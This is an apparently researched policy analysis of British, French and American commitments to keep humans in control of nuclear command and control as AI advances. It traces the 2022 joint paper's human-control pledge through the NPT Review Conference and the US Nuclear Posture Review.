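The fullest review of the British material is Saltini (2023), *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*. The European Leadership Network, a research group, commissioned it as one of four reviews of how nuclear-armed states think about the subject, using money from the US State Department's arms control bureau. Saltini compared the ministry's two papers with the work of British academics and think tanks.

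Saltini found that officials assert human political control over nuclear weapons without exploring how AI might be used in nuclear weapons systems. They give little detail on any plan to bring AI into NC3, and on strategic stability they say little more than that AI could help or harm it. She thought the strategy left it unclear how AI in nuclear decision-making might cause unintended escalation. She did not expect Britain to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons, but she criticised the ministry for stating a conclusion without doing the analysis.

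Independent experts had done more of it. One passage that Saltini quotes argues for human control without assuming that people are wiser than machines. Human errors tend to be individual and seldom repeat in the same way, whereas AI systems could all fail at once and go on failing. The same passage also contains a warning about people, who add little to what a program would do if they only follow a checklist. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California went ahead with a test of an intercontinental missile because their protocol called for it, without asking whether that was wise in the middle of a crisis.

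Another author in her review argues that machine learning is too unpredictable for nuclear command, and also unnecessary, since older rule-based programs would be enough to automate it further. If so, a government could build a dead hand without modern AI. Britain's promise would still cover such a system, because it holds whatever technology the ministry uses.

Secrecy must explain some of the official silence, since details of NC3 would help an attacker, but it does not explain all of it. Without describing any actual system, the ministry could have said whether AI may assess a warning of attack or draft the options that a prime minister sees. A House of Lords committee took evidence on these questions in 2023.

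### The French president's authority

French writers sometimes call their country's arrangement a "nuclear monarchy". *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)* (Rocha 2024) traces its legal basis. Article 5 of the 1958 Constitution makes the president the guarantor of national independence and of the integrity of the territory, but does not mention nuclear weapons. In 1964, when the first French nuclear bomber went on alert, a decree explicitly gave the president authority over the nuclear forces. Governments revised the decree in 1996 and 2010 but kept that authority intact.

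The president would give the order from Jupiter, a command post beneath the Élysée Palace. It would go to the chief of the defence staff, whom the 1996 decree makes responsible for having the forces carry it out. That officer and the president's personal chief of staff would take part in the final discussion. The president would very probably also consult the defence council of senior ministers, but would alone make the decision.

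A second chain, under the authority of the prime minister, runs alongside the first to check the order. The armed forces minister must ensure that an order can go out at any time and can only come from a legitimate authority. The chief of the defence staff must ensure that the forces do what the president ordered and nothing else. Each step requires authentication codes. France thus addresses the "always/never" dilemma by having many people check an order that only the president may give.

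Rocha describes this as assertive control, in which the political leader keeps authority over the weapons in peace and in war. Under the alternative, delegative control, commanders hold that authority on the leader's behalf. Some scholars, including Peter Feaver, who first drew the distinction, class France as delegative. Rocha agrees with French analysts who find political control at every stage. He also points out that presidents need this control to use the forces for signalling. French doctrine provides for a final warning to an aggressor, and a president could hardly send one if commanders were free to act on their own.

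As Rocha describes them, these rules do not prevent a president from approving responses in advance and leaving software to pick one. The Pentagon handbook that the American commission quoted has the same gap.

French doctrine makes that scenario unlikely because it relies on the president's judgement. France threatens retaliation for attacks on its "vital interests" but refuses to say exactly what these are, so that an adversary cannot work out how far it may safely go. In *French nuclear deterrence and Europe*, Admiral Bernard Rogel (2025), the president's special chief of staff from 2016 to 2020, writes that the president defines these interests and assesses any threat to them. He also writes that deterrence depends on nobody doubting the president's determination, and on a "responsive, short and vertical chain of command". Taken alone, that could be an argument for automation, since software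 does not hesitate, but a dead hand needs its triggers specified beforehand. A president could specify them in secret, but would then give up the freedom to judge each threat as it arises.

AI could enter French nuclear communications indirectly. France has a transmission system, RETIAIRE, that carries only nuclear orders, and officials want to keep nuclear and conventional communications apart. Yet RETIAIRE relies partly on RAMSES, a hardened network that conventional operations also use. If the armed forces adopted AI software to manage ordinary traffic on RAMSES, it might therefore help transmit a nuclear order without anyone having decided to put AI into nuclear command. An independent backup, SYDEREC, uses its own antennas and tethered balloons.

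### Macron's speech of February 2020

French presidents traditionally set out nuclear doctrine in a speech. Emmanuel Macron gave his on 7 February 2020 at the École de Guerre, the staff college in Paris. In *Discours du Président Emmanuel Macron sur la stratégie de défense*, Macron (2020) reminded the officers that no head of state had been back there since Charles de Gaulle, who had spoken at the college in November 1959. IRSEM (2020), the French armed forces' strategic research institute, found some of the speech's tone new but judged it well in line with tradition.

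Macron called the nuclear force "our final recourse" and the guarantor of France's vital interests, as reported in Euronews' *Macron calls for coordinated EU nuclear defence strategy with France at centre* (2020). The Arms Control Association's *France Offers Nuclear Deterrent to All Europe* quotes the passage closest to the question of control, in which Macron said the deterrent ensures "our freedom to assess, make decisions, and take action". Those three verbs correspond closely to the stages of a nuclear decision, but he meant France's freedom from pressure by other states, not a person's freedom from a machine. One might argue, though Macron did not do so in this passage, that a president who relied on an assessment no official could explain would have lost some of that freedom.

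In a new offer to Europe in 2020, Macron invited other countries to join a strategic dialogue and take some part in French deterrence exercises. He said that France's vital interests now had a European dimension. In *Nuclear Deterrence in French Security Policy* (2020), the Polish research institute PISM wrote that Macron's ideas deserved close attention. The proposals did not cover the decision to use the weapons. Rogel explains that French officials would resist sharing that decision because deterrence would lose its credibility if more people controlled the weapons.

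Two other parts of French doctrine affect how much AI could matter. Fayet (2023), in *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, quotes the president as saying that France will "never take part in a nuclear battle" or respond by degrees. France allows itself only one nuclear warning shot, and after that a strike meant to inflict unacceptable damage on the enemy's centres of power. A president with so few choices has less use for software that generates and ranks options during a crisis. France also has no early-warning system of its own and does not base its posture on detecting an incoming attack, so there is less for AI to do in the first two steps of the chain. Fayet reports that, for such reasons, France's official view is that AI does not make its deterrent less credible.

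### The refusal of full autonomy in 2019

France had come closest to a rule about machines and killing in April 2019, when Florence Parly, then minister for the armed forces, gave a speech on AI and defence at Saclay, near Paris. In Fayet's summary of the policy, France will not develop lethal autonomous weapons or leave life-or-death decisions to a machine acting on its own, "beyond any human control".

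The qualifications matter, as they do in the British companion paper, because a government could permit a great deal of automation before a machine acted beyond *any* human control. Two of the principles that go with the refusal are firmer, requiring the armed forces to keep "sufficient" human control and a commander to remain responsible throughout. None of this was written for nuclear weapons, but it would be strange for a government to forbid drones to kill autonomously and then let a computer start a nuclear war.

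Pierre Réal, a French general, made the same point in an essay on the strategic challenge of AI, which he wrote while at a senior staff course and published in May 2019. He concluded that an AI that would carry out a nuclear mission from beginning to end without supervision "cannot be accepted in French doctrine", whatever other powers chose to do. He thought that combining such an AI with an autonomous command system would make the reliability of the whole arrangement very uncertain.

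Réal favoured some uses of AI in nuclear matters. Fayet reports that he would welcome any help AI could give in analysing an attack and presenting the situation to the authorities, because it would save time. He also expected AI to become very good at tracking enemy missile launchers and submarines. He feared that a nuclear power that refused AI even in unrelated systems might weaken its own deterrent, since a nuclear bomber has to get past the same air defences as any other aircraft. He also imagined an adversary boasting about the role of AI in its nuclear forces. France, unsure how much the adversary had really delegated, might hold back for fear of setting off an unstable system. A public promise of human control would reduce that uncertainty if it were believed.

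The systems France was developing were far from autonomous nuclear weapons. According to Fayet, none would carry nuclear weapons or have a main role in deterrence. Some might fly alongside the strategic bombers, and underwater drones might clear the channel that missile submarines use to leave Brest.

### Why French documents avoid the subject

Fayet, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, wrote her review for the same series as Saltini's. She examined official strategies, doctrine and speeches, the work of French think tanks, and articles by serving and former officers. None of the official documents dealt directly with AI in nuclear command, or even with the wider connection between AI and nuclear strategy, whereas Saltini had found one British sentence on the subject, with little analysis behind it.

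She offers several explanations. Few people in France work on these questions, and many of those who do think AI is too immature to deserve serious attention in doctrine. The French debate on deterrence is also conservative, so bringing AI into it would reduce the "purity" of the doctrine, and most officials in the field treat AI as a "non-subject". Presidential secrecy partly explains why a concept paper on AI by the armed forces' doctrine centre does not discuss nuclear strategy. That strategy belongs to the president and his personal chief of staff, and the centre had no direct link to the nuclear staff, so it could not discuss the subject.

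Fayet describes the prevailing attitude with some impatience. People say either that AI in nuclear command is so dangerous that talking about it would invite catastrophe, or that nuclear command is so sensitive that nobody would ever put AI into it, so there is no need to discuss the problem "because it will never happen". She thinks this reticence will do harm in the long run. The disarmament group Initiatives pour le désarmement nucléaire had objected to it earlier, when a report on military AI from Fayet's own institute left out nuclear deterrence.

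French officials had views on AI and nuclear deterrence even though published documents did not address the subject. Fayet notes that they separate "strategic tasks" such as nuclear deterrence, which humans must carry out, from tasks where AI can help, citing the risk of badly trained algorithms and badly labelled data. In early 2023, Emmanuel Chiva, the head of the French arms procurement agency, told a member of parliament who had asked about AI that France's competitors and adversaries were already using such techniques to improve early warning, and that this did not undermine the foundations of French deterrence. He proposed to keep watching developments with 2050 or 2060 in mind, a long horizon for a technology that was changing from year to year.

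The next major French policy document, *France Strategic Review 2022* (SGDSN, 2022), came out in November 2022, after the joint paper. The SGDSN is the secretariat that coordinates national security policy for the prime minister. Macron (2022) presented the review in Toulon on 9 November, in *Discours du Président Emmanuel Macron sur la Revue nationale stratégique*. The review's first objective is a robust and credible nuclear deterrent. Fayet cites it on the use of AI to sort the growing volume of sensor data so that human analysts can concentrate on what matters. But she counts it among the documents that do not address AI in nuclear command, so the government seems not to have repeated the promise in the joint paper it had signed three months earlier.

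### A national promise and a shared one

By the end of 2022, Britain had made its own commitment that mentioned AI and then joined its allies in another. The only known French commitment is the joint one. Fayet cites no others, and in late 2023 she was still calling for further declarations to clarify, at least between allies, what the use of AI in the nuclear field means. France could have made a separate statement in 2022, since a survey of strategies and doctrine might miss a line in a diplomat's speech to the Review Conference.

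The difference is little evidence of which country is likelier to automate a launch. In one respect, France had a stricter chain of command than Britain, since French crews need codes at every stage before they can use their weapons, while British submarines have no such locks. The two countries differed in what they had told other governments. Anyone who wanted to hold Britain to its word in July 2022 could quote a sentence from the Ministry of Defence. France had made no equivalent statement, so a promise about machines had to be inferred from a decree on presidential authority and a policy on conventional weapons.

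## The joint paper at the August 2022 Review Conference

The tenth Review Conference of the NPT met in New York from 1 to 26 August 2022. The pandemic had delayed it four times, according to Wan in *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), is dated 29 July. It is three pages long, and the promise of human control is one sentence on the last page.

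### Russia's war and the disarmament list

The three governments began with the leaders' statement of January 2022, in which all five nuclear-weapon states affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They offered the practices in the paper as examples of how they were carrying it out, and called themselves "responsible custodians of nuclear weapons". In the same paragraph they condemned Russia, which had joined the statement seven weeks before invading Ukraine, for its "reckless nuclear actions", and wanted it to recommit itself to the statement "in words and deeds". They did not name China, the fifth party to the statement, anywhere in the paper.

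The governments then listed five disarmament measures. They said they would seek to limit nuclear competition through verifiable treaties and less formal steps. They supported the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, and would keep their own moratoriums on test explosions. They asked "all relevant states" to voluntarily stop producing fissile material for weapons and to start negotiating a treaty on its production. They would continue giving security assurances to non-nuclear-weapon states, which include promises not to use nuclear weapons against them. They would also keep studying how states could verifiably eliminate their arsenals.

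Before turning to risk reduction, the governments rejected "irresponsible rhetoric" about nuclear use meant as "military coercion, intimidation or blackmail". They wrote that their own nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war", and that any state should consider using such weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence. They conceded that risk reduction "does not replace disarmament obligations". Both points were disputed in New York.

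### Item 5(vii) and its neighbours

Paragraph 5 lists nine items on risk reduction. In the seventh, the governments state, "Consistent with long-standing policy, we will maintain human control and involvement for all ..." The commitment therefore covers some actions before and after the launch order, as well as the order itself.

The items on either side of it also concern what would happen in a crisis. In item (v), the governments said that they continued to set up procedures for "a deliberate process", so that leaders would have "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". They did not say how much time is sufficient. The promise is easy for Britain and France to keep, because they do not plan around a warning of incoming missiles. It is harder to reconcile with the American option of launch under attack, which might leave a president less than ten minutes to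 decide.

In item (vi), on custody of the weapons, the governments said they had measures and laws to keep them "safe, secure and under persistent positive control" and so prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations, which is the "never" half of the always/never dilemma. The phrase has to be loose enough to cover both the codes that French crews need and the British submarines' lack of locks. In item (viii), the three governments said they were ready to work on secure communication channels among the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states, which they called a "modest step".

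The other five items are more general:

- preserving the record of non-use since 1945 (i)
- dialogue with other states (ii)
- openness about nuclear policy and budgets (iii)
- not aiming nuclear weapons at any other state's territory (iv)
- research on verifying disarmament (ix)

The governments "seek to foster" dialogue and "are ready to work" on crisis lines. They used "will" to commit themselves to something in future only in the items on targeting and human control, so the promise of human control is firm by the standards of the list.

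### An old policy, with no mention of AI

The governments presented human control as something they already practised. This is well supported for the decision to launch, which all three had long reserved for one political leader.

The public record before July 2022 contains much less about the actions that inform the decision. Neither the Pentagon rule that the American commission quoted nor Britain's promise in June specified who or what must assess a warning, and France had made no public statement on the subject. The policy may have existed in classified guidance, but the governments cited no earlier document, so outsiders could not check how old it was or whether it had ever been written down for these actions.

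Calling the policy old also meant that none of the three governments had to announce a change or give anything up, which must have made the sentence easier to agree on. It makes a later retreat slightly more awkward too, since a government would be abandoning its traditional practice rather than a policy it adopted in 2022.

The governments also wrote that they were ready to help "identify elements of risk reduction that the Review Conference could endorse", and gave the nine items as examples. Because the Conference adopts its final document by consensus, endorsement would have required Russia and China to accept a text on human control, as the American commission had wanted.

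Yet the item was poorly suited to that purpose, because it describes what "we" will do, and a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states could not adopt it without rewriting it. The governments asked others to follow their example on transparency, in item (iii), but not on human control. The joint paper also omits Britain's June appeal to other nuclear states, unless one reads it into the title, which refers to nuclear-weapon states in general.

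The three-page paper also does not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or automation, so its commitment, like Britain's, applies whatever technology a government uses. But a diplomat who had not followed the American debate since 2019 could easily have read item (vii) as a routine assurance about military discipline, like the item before it.

### How the three governments presented it

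On the opening day, ministers from the three countries introduced the paper in one sentence of the UK government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022), saying that it described responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states and illustrated how their governments would carry forward the January statement. They repeated several of the paper's points, including the value of the record of non-use, the security assurances and the condemnation of Russia's nuclear rhetoric. They also discussed Iran, North Korea and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

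The ministers did not mention human control. They probably would have if the three governments had considered it one of their main offers to the Conference.

Observers' reports of the national speeches point the same way. Adam Scheinman, the head of the American delegation, defended the treaty in his closing statement as an irreplaceable cornerstone of the international order and told delegates that "we do agree on more than we disagree". Acheson (2022), in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 17, No. 6*, reported that in the disarmament debate on 15 August the American delegation argued that modernising its arsenal helped to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. The British delegation said it did not recognise the concept of "vertical proliferation", which means the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. Acheson was writing as a disarmament campaigner and chose remarks to criticise, so this is not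 a full record. Still, the remarks defended the three arsenals and did not promote the measures in the joint paper.

### Two other risk-reduction packages

The Conference had other risk reduction proposals before it, some with much more support. The most developed was the Stockholm Initiative's *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022). The Initiative is a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that promotes disarmament through "stepping stones", 22 so far. Its paper listed 31 countries as supporters, including close American allies such as Germany, Japan and Canada. The three governments had noted the Initiative's proposals "with interest" in their own paper.

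The package had three parts. First, the Conference would make a political declaration acknowledging, among other things, that it was in humanity's interest that nuclear weapons never be used again. The nuclear-weapon states would then renew their commitments and discuss a list of specific risks, perhaps in a working group. Finally, the Conference would set up a process to check on progress.

The Stockholm Initiative's package mentions AI twice. In one passage, the group asked the five nuclear-weapon states to work on steps to stop new technologies, such as cyber capabilities, AI and machine learning, from creating nuclear risks or worsening old ones. It also asked them to consider how some technologies might reduce the danger. In the other passage, it asked for more research on the subject. It did not ask any government to promise human control of nuclear decisions.

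The process was the most ambitious part. It would make risk reduction a standing item at every meeting before the next Review Conference. Two facilitators, one from a nuclear-weapon state and one from a non-nuclear-weapon state, would lead discussions between meetings and report back. Governments would describe their risk-reduction measures in national reports, and the UN might set up an expert group. In their paper, France, Britain and the United States had made a specific promise about human control but had not provided for any reporting on it. Under the Stockholm process, other states could at least have asked them each year what they had done to keep the promise.

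*Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022), sponsored by Austria and 16 other states, went further in its demands. The sponsors, including Mexico, Nigeria and Kazakhstan, wrote that luck, more than control procedures, seemed to have prevented disaster on several occasions. They thought automation had increased "the potential for error and fast-tracked escalation" and listed "the growing automation of weapon systems" among the causes of rising risk. Their remedies included protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack, having all nuclear-armed states promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and ending launch under attack.

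That last demand bears directly on human control, because a leader whose government gives up launch under attack no longer has to decide within minutes from sensor data that few people have had time to question. The 17 states' proposal would have removed much of the time pressure that makes automation attractive. The three governments promised sufficient time and human involvement, but did not offer to change any force posture to guarantee them.

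Both packages were revisions, from the second week of the Conference, of papers with lower official numbers than the joint paper. The first versions were therefore probably older than the joint paper, and neither package was a reply to it. AI and automation were already on the agenda in New York, in other governments' proposals.

### Objections from non-nuclear states and campaigners

The joint paper's distinction between kinds of nuclear threat drew the most criticism. Rosa Hernández and Kimball (2022), in *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*, report that France, Britain, the United States and their NATO allies wanted the Conference to condemn coercive threats such as Vladimir Putin's, but not threats that serve defence and deterrence. Many states, including Austria, Costa Rica and Ireland, rejected this distinction, holding that all threats to use nuclear weapons break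 international law and the UN Charter. Delegates could agree only that the nuclear-weapon states should refrain from "any inflammatory rhetoric concerning the use of nuclear weapons", with no exception for deterrence.

The joint paper is based on the idea that some states possess nuclear weapons responsibly, and the promise of human control is one of the practices meant to demonstrate that responsibility. A government that considers every nuclear threat unlawful has little reason to be reassured by a promise that a human would make the threat or carry it out.

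Some states had a related worry about risk reduction as a whole. On 4 August the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states including Egypt, Brazil and South Africa, supported urgent proposals to reduce nuclear risk, but only as a means to disarmament. Without that link, its speaker said, such measures at best "sustained the illusion that humans could live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". According to the NPT Review Conference's *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2022) of the disarmament committee, the Arab Group complained that some nuclear-weapon states were diluting their duty to disarm by placing conditions on it. The European Union was more welcoming, recognising the benefits of concrete work on risk reduction.

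The coalition's objection has some force when applied to human control, because the three governments could keep their promise indefinitely without dismantling any warheads. This explains why states that had waited decades for disarmament did not treat the nine items as much of a concession. The promise still has value for them, since an accidental launch would also harm countries such as Egypt or Brazil.

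Campaigners largely shared this impatience. Acheson objected that the drafts had no deadlines or ways of holding governments to account. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals* was the harshest, accusing the nuclear-weapon states of arriving with "every intention to prevaricate" about their lack of progress. Hallam (2022), who had campaigned on the risk of nuclear war for years, often feeling almost alone, was kinder. In *Another View of the NPT Review Conference*, he found far more emphasis on risk reduction in 2022 than at any earlier conference.

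None of these observers discussed item (vii), the sentence for which people now remember the joint paper, and it seems to have attracted hardly any notice at the time. Wan cited the paper for its criticism of Russia and its phrase about responsible custodians, and Rosa Hernández and Kimball cited it for the passage on threats.

### Russia and China

Accounts of the Conference contain no Russian or Chinese response to the promise of human control. Both delegations had larger disputes with the three governments. Russia and Ukraine accused each other of shelling the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had occupied since March.

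China criticised American and British plans to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarine technology, calling them a "flagrant violation" of the treaty's purpose. It also objected to the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries, and warned that it would respond if anyone tried to copy that arrangement in the Asia-Pacific. These complaints directly challenged the claim that the United States and Britain were models of responsible conduct.

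China opposed one of the joint paper's requests, a voluntary halt to producing fissile material for weapons, and the halt disappeared from the negotiated text. Wan cites analysts who identified similar red lines for Britain, on unconditional security assurances, and for France, on any discussion of no-first-use policies. Observers could therefore work out who had objected to several of the abandoned ideas, but they named no objector to human control.

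### The promise and the successive drafts

Delegates wrote the final document in stages. Main Committee I handled disarmament, and its smaller Subsidiary Body 1 worked on disarmament and security assurances. Neither agreed on a text, so the chairs issued papers on their own authority. The Conference president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, combined these with the results of the other committees in a draft of 22 August. Meanwhile, Finnish ambassador Jarmo Viinanen led private talks among about two dozen states, including all five nuclear-weapon states. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists two further revisions on 25 August, the day before the Conference ended.

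The NPT Review Conference's *Draft Report of Subsidiary Body 1* (2022), from 12 August, lists eight immediate measures for the nuclear-weapon states, none of them on human control. The closest is a commitment to understand and minimise "vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities", and to avoid any action involving them that could increase nuclear risks. In one way this was stricter than the joint paper, because a state could keep a person involved at every step and still break such a commitment by installing software that made a false alarm more likely.

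On 16 August 2022 the NPT Review Conference had a revised draft from the main committee. The draft dealt with risk reduction in two general paragraphs, without mentioning human control, and described risk reduction as an interim measure that "does not legitimize the continued existence of nuclear weapons".

The last version is the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022). It ends with a long list of future actions, and most of the joint paper's risk-reduction items have a counterpart there:

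| Item in the joint paper | Nearest action in the final text |
|---|---|
| (i) Preserving non-use | "every effort to ensure that nuclear weapons are never used again" |
| (ii) Dialogue | Regular dialogue on doctrines and arsenals, and on "emerging technologies" |
| (iii) Transparency | More openness about arsenals, policies and capabilities |
| (iv) No targeting | "maintain the practice of not targeting each other or any other state" |
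| (v) Time for leaders | Procedures "to increase the time available for decision-making" |
| (vi) Safe and positive control | Only a general commitment to reduce the risk of accident |
| (vii) Human control and involvement | None |
| (viii) Crisis communications | "crisis-proof communication lines" |
| (ix) Verification research | Support for work on verifying disarmament |

The resemblance does not prove that negotiators copied from the joint paper. The Stockholm package also included crisis lines and dialogue, and the word "maintain" in the targeting commitment implies that the five nuclear-weapon states already followed the practice. But the commitments on targeting and decision time are not in Subsidiary Body 1's first draft, so delegates added them later. Delegates were evidently willing to accept ideas close to human control, and their commitment on decision time went further than the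 joint paper, which promises only that leaders will have enough time to decide.

The promise of human control was not in any of these three texts. It may have been added to another draft and later removed, as happened with no first use, which was in the early disarmament drafts but was removed before Zlauvinen's version. Human control was not among the actions in the final text.

The simplest explanation is that nobody pushed for it. The ministers had not mentioned it on 1 August, and the three governments had not drafted it in a form the Conference could use. This inference can't be confirmed because the subsidiary bodies met behind closed doors and, Acheson reports, most of the nuclear-armed states told the main committee they would submit their corrections to the draft in writing.

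There may also have been a problem of principle. Many delegations wanted the Conference to declare that nuclear weapons must never be used again, but a sentence about how people would inform and execute a decision to use them implies that such a decision could be legitimate. Delegates who had objected to defensive nuclear threats would probably have objected to that implication too, if asked.

### Russia blocks the final document

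The Conference failed over Ukraine. In the final text, the parties would have expressed "grave concern" about military activities near Ukrainian nuclear plants and stressed the importance of control by Ukraine's competent authorities over plants such as Zaporizhzhia. They would also have supported efforts to restore the safety of nuclear facilities within Ukraine's internationally recognised borders. Another paragraph referred to the 1994 memorandum, which gave Ukraine security assurances when it joined the treaty without nuclear weapons. The text did not name Russia as responsible for any of this.

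Zlauvinen said afterwards that Russia raised its objections on the last day. It called parts of the text "blatantly political" and asked for changes to the passages on the power plant and the memorandum. Other states would not accept the changes, and because the Conference works by consensus, one state's refusal was enough to block agreement. The previous Review Conference, in 2015, had also ended without agreement, mainly because of a dispute about the Middle East.

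Russia argued, with some justification, that many delegations were unhappy with the document. Costa Rica's ambassador found it well below expectations, and the New Agenda Coalition would have joined the consensus only reluctantly. But no other state said it would block the text, and Hallam describes the document as what everyone except Russia would agree to. The parties did agree on some procedural matters, including a working group on improving their reviews of the treaty and a date of 2026 for the next Review Conference.

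In its *2022 NPT Review Conference* commentary, the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy expected the failed text to remain an important informal reference point. The text could not serve as one for human control, because the Conference would not have endorsed the three governments' promise even if Russia had accepted the wording on Zaporizhzhia.

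## The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022

Two months after the Review Conference failed, the United States published its own promise of human control in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). Much of the wording matches the promise in the joint paper. The most visible difference is the phrase "in the loop", which appears in neither that promise nor Britain's.

### The promise on page 13

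The Department of Defense wrote, "In all cases, the United States will maintain a human 'in the loop' for ..."

The sentence closes a paragraph on unintended escalation, which the department says can follow from the accidental or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The department thinks the United States has this risk under control. It says American land-based missiles are on "day-to-day alert", not "hair trigger" alert, and have several layers of safeguards. Sensors that can survive an attack would detect and identify it. The president would therefore have enough time to gather information and weigh the options, with room for full deliberation in "the most plausible scenarios".

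The department says the United States keeps the ability to fire during an attack but "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response", because its forces can withstand a first strike. A president could still choose to launch under attack, as the department denies only that deterrence depends on that choice.

On the day the NPR came out, Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, disputed part of this in *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* (Young 2022). He called the denial of hair-trigger alert disingenuous, because one phone call and a code shorter than a tweet could launch hundreds of missiles in under five minutes. He welcomed the statement that the forces could withstand an attack, because it meant that a president could wait. But he objected that the posture as a whole still allowed for a president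 having ten minutes to decide. Young was worried about a launch that a president had authorised, whereas the safeguards slow down an unauthorised one.

The department made its claim about full deliberation only for the most plausible scenarios, but it promised a human in the loop "in all cases". Those cases include a surprise attack, in which the people involved might not have time to think.

### No mention of AI

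The text of the NPR does not mention artificial intelligence. It comes closest nine pages after the promise, in a list of ways to protect the next generation of NC3, which includes better warning and attack assessment and "advanced decision support technology". The phrase could mean AI or ordinary software for displaying and sending information. Either way, the department was planning new tools for informing the president, work in which it had promised to keep people involved.

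The Department of Defense's *2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022), published in the same volume as the Nuclear Posture Review, does mention AI. It lists AI among several technologies whose new uses might change physical combat and disrupt American supply chains, but that passage does not connect AI with nuclear decisions.

The link between the promise and AI therefore comes from outside the document, from the history of the phrase "in the loop" and the American commission's request for a statement in the NPR. The commission had wanted the government to rule out AI by name, but the department did not.

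### From March to October

The Biden administration began the Nuclear Posture Review (NPR) in mid-2021. *Biden Policy Allows First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Kimball, 2022) reports that NATO allies heard the results at a summit in Brussels on 24 March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. Four days later, the White House sent Congress the classified National Defense Strategy, with the NPR as an annex. The administration issued a fact sheet the next day, according to *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review a Failure* (Young, 2022). Officials expected to publish an unclassified version in April.

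The United States finished its classified review before it issued the joint paper with Britain and France, dated 29 July 2022, but did not publish the unclassified version until 27 October. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the likely reason for the delay, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. The public therefore saw the three governments' shared commitment to human control three months before the American one.

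Nothing made public in the spring shows that the classified review contained the promise. Officials described the review to Kimball in late March, and his report covers first use, new weapons and arms control but not human control.

The administration wanted to cancel a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines. Kimball (2022), in *Biden's Disappointing Nuclear Posture Review*, blamed the seven-month delay for the administration's failure to persuade Congress to stop funding the missile.

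### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Joint paper, July 2022 | NPR, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | "our special charge to be responsible custodians of nuclear weapons" | "a special charge to be responsible custodians of these nuclear capabilities" |
| Effect of nuclear use | "would fundamentally change the nature of a conflict" | "would fundamentally alter the nature of a conflict" |
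| Time to decide | "a deliberate process allowing leaders sufficient time to gather information" | "a deliberative process allowing the President sufficient time to gather information" |
| Human role | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" |
| Decisions covered | "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | "decisions by the President to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" |

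In both texts, the clause on time continues "and consider courses of action". The texts are also arranged similarly. France, the United Kingdom and the United States covered time, safeguards against accidents and human control in three consecutive items, and the Pentagon covered them in one paragraph.

The two sentences are too similar for this to be a coincidence. The United States is the only government that helped write both texts, so American officials probably reused the wording from one in the other, but it is unclear which came first. They may have taken the sentence from the classified review and offered it to Britain and France, or the three governments may have written it together for the Review Conference and the Pentagon then adapted it for the public NPR.

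Both texts could also have drawn on an older document. This certainly explains another match between them, the idea that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", which both took from the leaders' statement of January 2022.

There is some evidence that the American text came first. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases National Defense Strategy, Missile Defense, Nuclear Posture Reviews*, officials developed the classified and public versions "in conjunction with one another". The two need not match sentence by sentence, however, and the department had seven months to edit the public one. The covering letter quotes a National Security Strategy that, according to the American Institute of Physics' *US Updates Stance on Nuclear Weapons, Missile Defense*, the White House had only just published, so the department was still working on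 at least the opening pages of the volume in October.

The differences in wording do not settle the question either. "Human control" is close to Britain's June wording, and "sovereign decisions" suits a paper by three states with different leaders. Britain and France could have added these phrases to an American draft, or the Americans could have later replaced them with "in the loop" and "the President". Only the classified text or the drafting records would show which happened.

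### What the department declined to do

As a candidate, Biden had supported a "sole purpose" policy, under which the United States would declare that its nuclear weapons exist only to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, to retaliate. According to Kimball's sources, national security adviser Jake Sullivan told Democratic lawmakers in July 2021 that Biden still favoured sole purpose.

The department concluded that both sole purpose and no first use would create "an unacceptable level of risk", because competitors were acquiring non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale. It kept sole purpose as a goal for later. It called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of the arsenal, which leaves room for other roles, and said that the United States would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances". The war in Ukraine cannot fully explain this retreat. In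 *The Biden Nuclear Posture Review*, published before the invasion, Mount (2022) already expected Biden to miss his goal of relying less on nuclear weapons.

The department also refused to lower the alert level of its land-based missiles. It argued that "de-alerting" them, or making them slower to launch, could give an enemy more reason to attack in a crisis. An enemy might also raise its own readiness as a form of pressure. As evidence of restraint, the department cited its practices of aiming its long-range missiles at the open ocean in peacetime and putting one warhead on each land-based missile, though it could add more to some of them.

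Leonor Tomero, a former senior Pentagon official for nuclear policy under Biden, was unimpressed by these examples. In *NPR 2022 Recognizes Importance of Risk Reduction* (Tomero 2022), she pointed out that ocean targeting dated from the 1990s and that the single warheads were there to meet the limits of New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range forces. She found no new ideas for reducing the risk of miscalculation. She did not discuss the commitment to keep a human in the loop, but her complaint about the lack of new ideas applies to it too, because the joint paper had already described human control as long-standing policy.

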